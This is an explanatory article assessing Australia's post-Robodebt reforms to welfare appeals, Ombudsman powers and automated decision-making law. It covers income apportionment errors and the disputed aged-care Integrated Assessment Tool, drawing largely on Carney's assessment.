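The Labor government promised changes that would make another Robodebt easier to stop. It replaced the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, revived an advisory council and gave the Ombudsman more power to obtain information. But the general law on automated decisions that it promised in 2023 was still at the consultation stage in September 2026.

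| Change | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Administrative Review Tribunal, with powers to publish decisions and refer systemic problems | In force since October 2024 |
| Administrative Review Council | Revived in 2024 |
| Duty on officials to assist the Ombudsman | Enacted in 2025 |
| Duty to disclose significant automated decisions in privacy policies | Begins on 10 December 2026 |
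| General law on automated decisions | Not in force |

### The Administrative Review Tribunal

The Administrative Review Tribunal (ART) replaced the AAT in October 2024. Welfare recipients must still go through an internal review before they can appeal to the ART. If that appeal fails, they can appeal to a second level within the tribunal. The ART differs from the AAT mainly in what it can do when it finds a mistake that may affect other people.

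The ART's president must now tell ministers, agencies and the Administrative Review Council about systemic problems in the decisions that come before the tribunal. As Carney explains in his assessment of the reforms, the agency concerned has three months to report to the Council on what it has done. The Council must cover these reports in its annual report, so the public can eventually see them.

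The president can also send a case that raises a significant issue to a new Guidance and Appeals Panel. Tribunal members other than judges must take the panel's decisions into account, which makes it harder for a department to cite disagreement among members as a reason to continue a disputed practice.

The ART can publish first-tier rulings with names removed. By the end of July 2025 it had published 55 first-tier and 49 second-tier decisions on social security. It had finished 4,358 social security cases by 30 June, so it had published roughly one in 40. That may be enough if it picks the important decisions. But second-tier welfare hearings, which were open to the public at the AAT, are now private, so outsiders depend more on what the tribunal chooses to publish.

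These powers would probably have shortened Robodebt. By the end of May 2017, about 29 AAT decisions had rejected averaging. If the tribunal's president had reported the problem then, DHS would have had to answer by the end of August, more than two years before it stopped relying on averaging alone. DHS could have answered that the scheme was lawful, and the tribunal could not have forced it to stop. But if the tribunal had also published the rulings, lawyers, journalists and the Ombudsman could have read them and asked why DHS had not appealed.

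All of this still depends on people having a final decision to appeal, which DHS sometimes avoided making. The government has consulted on widening the legal meaning of a "decision", but Carney writes that this work is unfinished. The tribunal may also have less time for each case. Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that large language models, the technology behind AI chatbots, have greatly increased the workload of many tribunals and complaints bodies.

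### The Council and the Ombudsman

The revived Administrative Review Council can again inquire into systemic problems, and in 2026 it finalised a statement on how agencies should carry out court and tribunal decisions. It can draw attention to a department that ignores rulings against it, but it cannot overrule the department. In 2017 it would also have needed a way to learn about rulings that the AAT kept private, and the new duty on the ART's president now provides one.

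A 2025 Act requires agency heads and their staff to assist the Ombudsman, and widens the office's access to records. These changes would have made it harder for DSS to withhold its 2014 legal advice from the Ombudsman in 2017, although the office did not challenge the scheme's legality even once it had the advice. Carney doubts that the new powers will be enough, because the Royal Commission found that the office had not used strong powers it already had, in a culture of "keeping in with government".

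### The promised law on automated decisions

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet says that in November 2023 the government committed to a "comprehensive and consistent legal framework" for automated decisions, in line with the Royal Commission's principles. The government held a public consultation from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). Officials spoke to 46 organisations and received more than 40 formal submissions.

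Carney criticises the consultation paper for asking about transparency and individual rights of review but neglecting enforcement and the monitoring body that the Royal Commission proposed.

In July 2026 the government announced that the Attorney-General would lead work on a framework for automated decision-making. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* describes it as one of five priorities for AI safety. The stated aim was "fair, accurate and transparent" decisions, but the announcement did not change the law.

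Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced her own bill on 7 September. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that the bill would implement both of the Royal Commission's recommendations on automation. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), agencies would have to assess the risks of a system, explain its decisions to the people affected and keep a human accountable. The bill would generally prevent agencies from automating decisions that require discretion.

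The bill would also create a public register of automated systems, overseen by the Ombudsman. At least 23 agencies use automated decisions, but only four disclose this on their websites, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026). The same page reports that the government is unlikely to support the bill. A spokesperson for the Attorney-General said consultations were continuing so that the government's own framework would be "appropriate, effective, and durable".

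Chaney's bill includes a ban on unlawful automation. By itself, the ban would have added little in 2015, because averaging was already unlawful. A compulsory risk assessment and a public register would have been more useful, because they would have let people outside the two departments ask how DHS calculated the debts before it sent hundreds of thousands of letters.

From 10 December 2026, privacy policies must disclose when a computer program uses personal information to make decisions that could significantly affect people. Carney notes that organisations will have to say that they use such a program, but not how it works. This would not have helped much with Robodebt, since people knew by 2017 that a computer was involved but could not find out exactly what it did.

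The other rule concerns legal authority. In its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the government's legislation, advises officials preparing a new law that a computer system needs express authority in legislation to make an administrative decision. The officials who proposed Robodebt told Cabinet that they did not need a new law, so they might never have consulted the drafters.

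### Income apportionment

Centrelink also had an older method of spreading people's earnings, called income apportionment, which used payslips rather than annual tax records. An employer's pay period often overlapped two Centrelink fortnights, so Centrelink divided the pay evenly over the days the payslip covered and counted each day's share in the fortnight where that day fell.

Suppose a payslip covers 14 days, with the first five in one Centrelink fortnight and the other nine in the next. The person earned $1,400, all from shifts in the first five days, and had no other income in either fortnight. Apportionment spreads this evenly at $100 a day, which puts $500 in the first fortnight and $900 in the second. Under the terms used in the earlier examples, a $500 benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $100, so the person loses $200 in the first fortnight and $400 in the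 second.

The person should have lost only the first fortnight's $500, because they earned nothing in the second, so apportionment takes $100 too much. If the payslip had been for $700, apportionment would have taken $50 too little, because it would have let the person keep the first $100 of earnings in both fortnights.

Both apportionment and averaging assume that people earn at a steady rate. But averaging could spread a year's wages over months without work, while apportionment moved earnings only between neighbouring fortnights.

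Someone who had an averaged debt recalculated by supplying old payslips could still have had the new figure calculated using apportionment. The class action did not address this, because its categories depend on whether a debt involved averaging.

Carney puts the number of overpayments and underpayments caused by wrong apportionment at 100,000 or more. This is a count of miscalculations, so it is not comparable with the 433,000 people who had unlawful Robodebts. Iain Anderson, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, examined the problem in *Lessons in Lawfulness* (August 2023). Carney cites this report to support his point that small errors in single fortnights could add up to large discrepancies over a long period.

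#### The rulings

In 2024 an AAT panel led by the tribunal's president, Justice Kyrou, found in *FTXB* that Centrelink had apparently not allocated a person's earnings to the correct fortnights. The departments responded much faster than they had to Robodebt. They suspended recovery of the debts affected by the ruling, reasonably promptly in Carney's view, and DSS issued a public statement on 23 October 2024.

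Kyrou then became the first to use the ART's referral power, sending the issue to the Administrative Review Council on 16 December 2024, about two months after the tribunal opened. The Council considered it on 31 March 2025 and declined to hold an inquiry.

The courts disagreed with the tribunal on how to correct the errors. The Federal Court decided *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2025) by two judges to one, and the High Court dismissed an appeal in 2026. The High Court held that if an official knows when a person was paid but cannot establish when they earned the money, the pay counts in the fortnight they received it. In the example, if nobody could establish when the worker did the shifts, Centrelink would count the whole $1,400 in the fortnight that included payday.

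#### Validating the old calculations

Before the High Court ruled, Parliament had passed the Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No 2) Act 2025, which retrospectively validated past apportionment and set up payments for people affected by it. Carney calls the compensation scheme "arbitrary".

There are good practical reasons for validating the calculations. To recalculate a debt under a test based on when someone earned the money, staff might need to know which days that person worked many years earlier, and a payslip may show only a total. Looking for that information could cost far more than an error of $50 or $100. Some people had also gained from apportionment, so a strict recalculation could have given them new debts. According to Carney, cost also led the British government to refuse to rebuild Universal Credit, its main benefit for people of working age,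 after similar findings about fluctuating earnings.

The first argument for recalculating is that errors add up. A $100 mistake repeated in ten fortnights is $1,000, and nobody can tell whether a particular person's error was small without doing the calculation. Missing records are also a weaker objection under the High Court's rule, because a payday is usually easier to establish than a pattern of shifts. The government could have recalculated debts on request for people who had payslips, and waived any extra amount they were found to owe. Validation also reduces the consequences for a department of getting the law wrong, since Parliament can make its past decisions lawful.

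The case for validation is strongest for people it protected from new debts, and weaker for people who could prove they had paid too much. The government treated partly averaged debts more generously, refunding all repayments.

### The aged-care assessment tool

In 2026 critics compared another government system, the Integrated Assessment Tool, to Robodebt, although it does not raise debts. The tool helps decide how much government-funded care an older person can receive at home. An assessor examines the person's needs and enters the information, which an algorithm uses to set a funding level and a priority. An official called an assessment delegate formally decides the funding level but must follow the method set by the rules, according to internal notes in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026).

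The department originally told assessors that they would be able to override the algorithm. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, the government decided to remove that power in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, and the change took effect on 1 November 2025. HelloCare (2026) reports that nobody had trialled the final version of the algorithm before its release.

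An appeal does not necessarily lead to a human decision. In The New Daily's *We said ‘never again’ after Robodebt*, Chaney writes that a reviewer, or the ART, can only order another assessment, after which the system decides again. A new assessment could help if the first assessor entered something incorrectly. But if the information was right and the scoring did not suit the person's condition, the second result could be the same.

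#### Complaints and reviews

HelloCare reports 989 requests for review between November 2025 and about June 2026, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the previous system. Aged Care Guide gives the outcomes of some requests. Reviewers affirmed 92 decisions, varied or set aside 132, and found that 102 requests had no legal standing. Applicants withdrew another 215.

Reviewers therefore changed about 59 per cent of the decisions they affirmed or altered. The tool's overall error rate is probably lower, because satisfied people had no reason to ask for a review. But the result is poor for a system that assessors cannot correct. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, had collected more than 150 examples of incorrect results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*.

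The Ombudsman announced an investigation into automated aged care assessments in April 2026. Australia's human rights and age discrimination commissioners welcomed it and called for human oversight and accessible review (Australian Human Rights Commission, *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026).

#### The government's response

Critics quoted in The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* said the department blamed assessors for wrong results. In June the health minister, Mark Butler, announced a three-month review of the tool. Egan (2026) reported in *Human oversight not part of IAT review* that the review would not consider whether people should be able to override the algorithm.

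The Senate then passed a bill to restore the override, which the Coalition, the Greens and the independent senator David Pocock sponsored and Labor opposed. Egan (2026) reported in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, promised the government would create its own oversight mechanism. Kate Chaney MP objected in *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) that the government's solution would cover only results that were "clearly incorrect".

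On 26 October the Ombudsman reported that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The government expected to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, but a Senate committee used its interim report to call for immediate legislation to let assessors override the algorithm, according to Yesil's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026), published on 29 November. The override bill had evidently not become law by that date.

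There is a reasonable case for limiting overrides, because if assessors could freely change any result, two people with the same needs might receive different amounts of help, and government spending would be harder to predict. But the government could allow an override when the assessor gives reasons and a senior colleague checks them. A record of those reasons would also help the department find faults in the scoring.

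The comparison with Robodebt is only partly fair. The aged-care tool uses current information collected by an assessor, and it doesn't create debts to the government. Its method also has a basis in the rules, which averaging lacked. But a lawful method can still produce the wrong result for a particular person, and that result is harder to challenge than a Robodebt debt, which tribunal members could reject because averaging was unlawful.

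### Carney's assessment and the government's

Carney tests the reforms by imagining a future scheme with all of Robodebt's faults except its illegality. He asks whether people would know that a computer had made the decision, whether they could appeal, and whether a successful appeal would help anyone else. He concludes that the government has restored adequate ways to correct individual mistakes but done much less to prevent a faulty system from harming large numbers of people.

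One ruling can now lead to action for everyone. This weakens his objection, which relies heavily on how few Robodebts reached the tribunal. In the apportionment case, the departments suspended debt recovery after a single authoritative decision, so finding a fault under the new system does not require thousands of appeals.

The Targeted Compliance Framework is an automated system that penalises job seekers who do not meet the conditions of their payments. In April 2022 a change in the law gave officials discretion over whether to cancel a payment, but the system kept cancelling payments as if cancellation were compulsory. Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds cancellation of income support payments under Target Compliance Framework* reports the Ombudsman's finding that these cancellations were unlawful.

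According to Carney, the ART did not detect or refer the problem, and the employment department took ten months to pause the penalties after recognising it. In December 2025 the department promised that public servants would again be involved in every decision to penalise someone. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) uses one man's complaint to explain why agencies need to be willing to check automated decisions.

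Carney wants a regulator that has enforcement powers and looks for harm without waiting for complaints. He would also give people full access to the workings of welfare algorithms that affect them, even if the government had to build its own software because private suppliers refused to disclose theirs. Such a regulator could have tested averaging before 2017. But it would depend on the government for its powers and budget, as the Administrative Review Council did before it lost its funding.

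Carney disagrees with Chaney about how to decide which systems need the strongest checks. Chaney would concentrate on high-risk decisions and leave simple ones, such as Medicare rebates, largely alone. Carney opposes ranking welfare decisions by risk because officials might have classed apportionment as low risk, given how small its errors were in any one fortnight. Chaney's approach would be cheaper to run across the whole government. For welfare, Carney's objection is strong unless the risk assessment counts how many times the system will repeat an error.

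The government agrees that changes to the rules are not enough. In its 2023 response, it endorsed the Royal Commission's warning about the culture that ministers set. It cited its new anti-corruption commission, a code of conduct for ministers, better protection for whistleblowers and a programme to strengthen the public service. It also said automation could make services faster and cheaper, and promised to gather evidence about recipients' needs before deciding to change a service.

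Carney thinks this last promise is unlikely to be kept for a large savings measure, because governments do not announce such measures before the budget. By the time recipients are consulted, ministers have already counted on the money. He suggests starting any such scheme as a trial and accepting that the savings may shrink as people report problems. He also considers it "heroic optimism" to rely on departments to correct themselves. He found the July 2026 commitment to a framework more promising than the earlier consultation, but lacking the detail needed to judge how well it would work.
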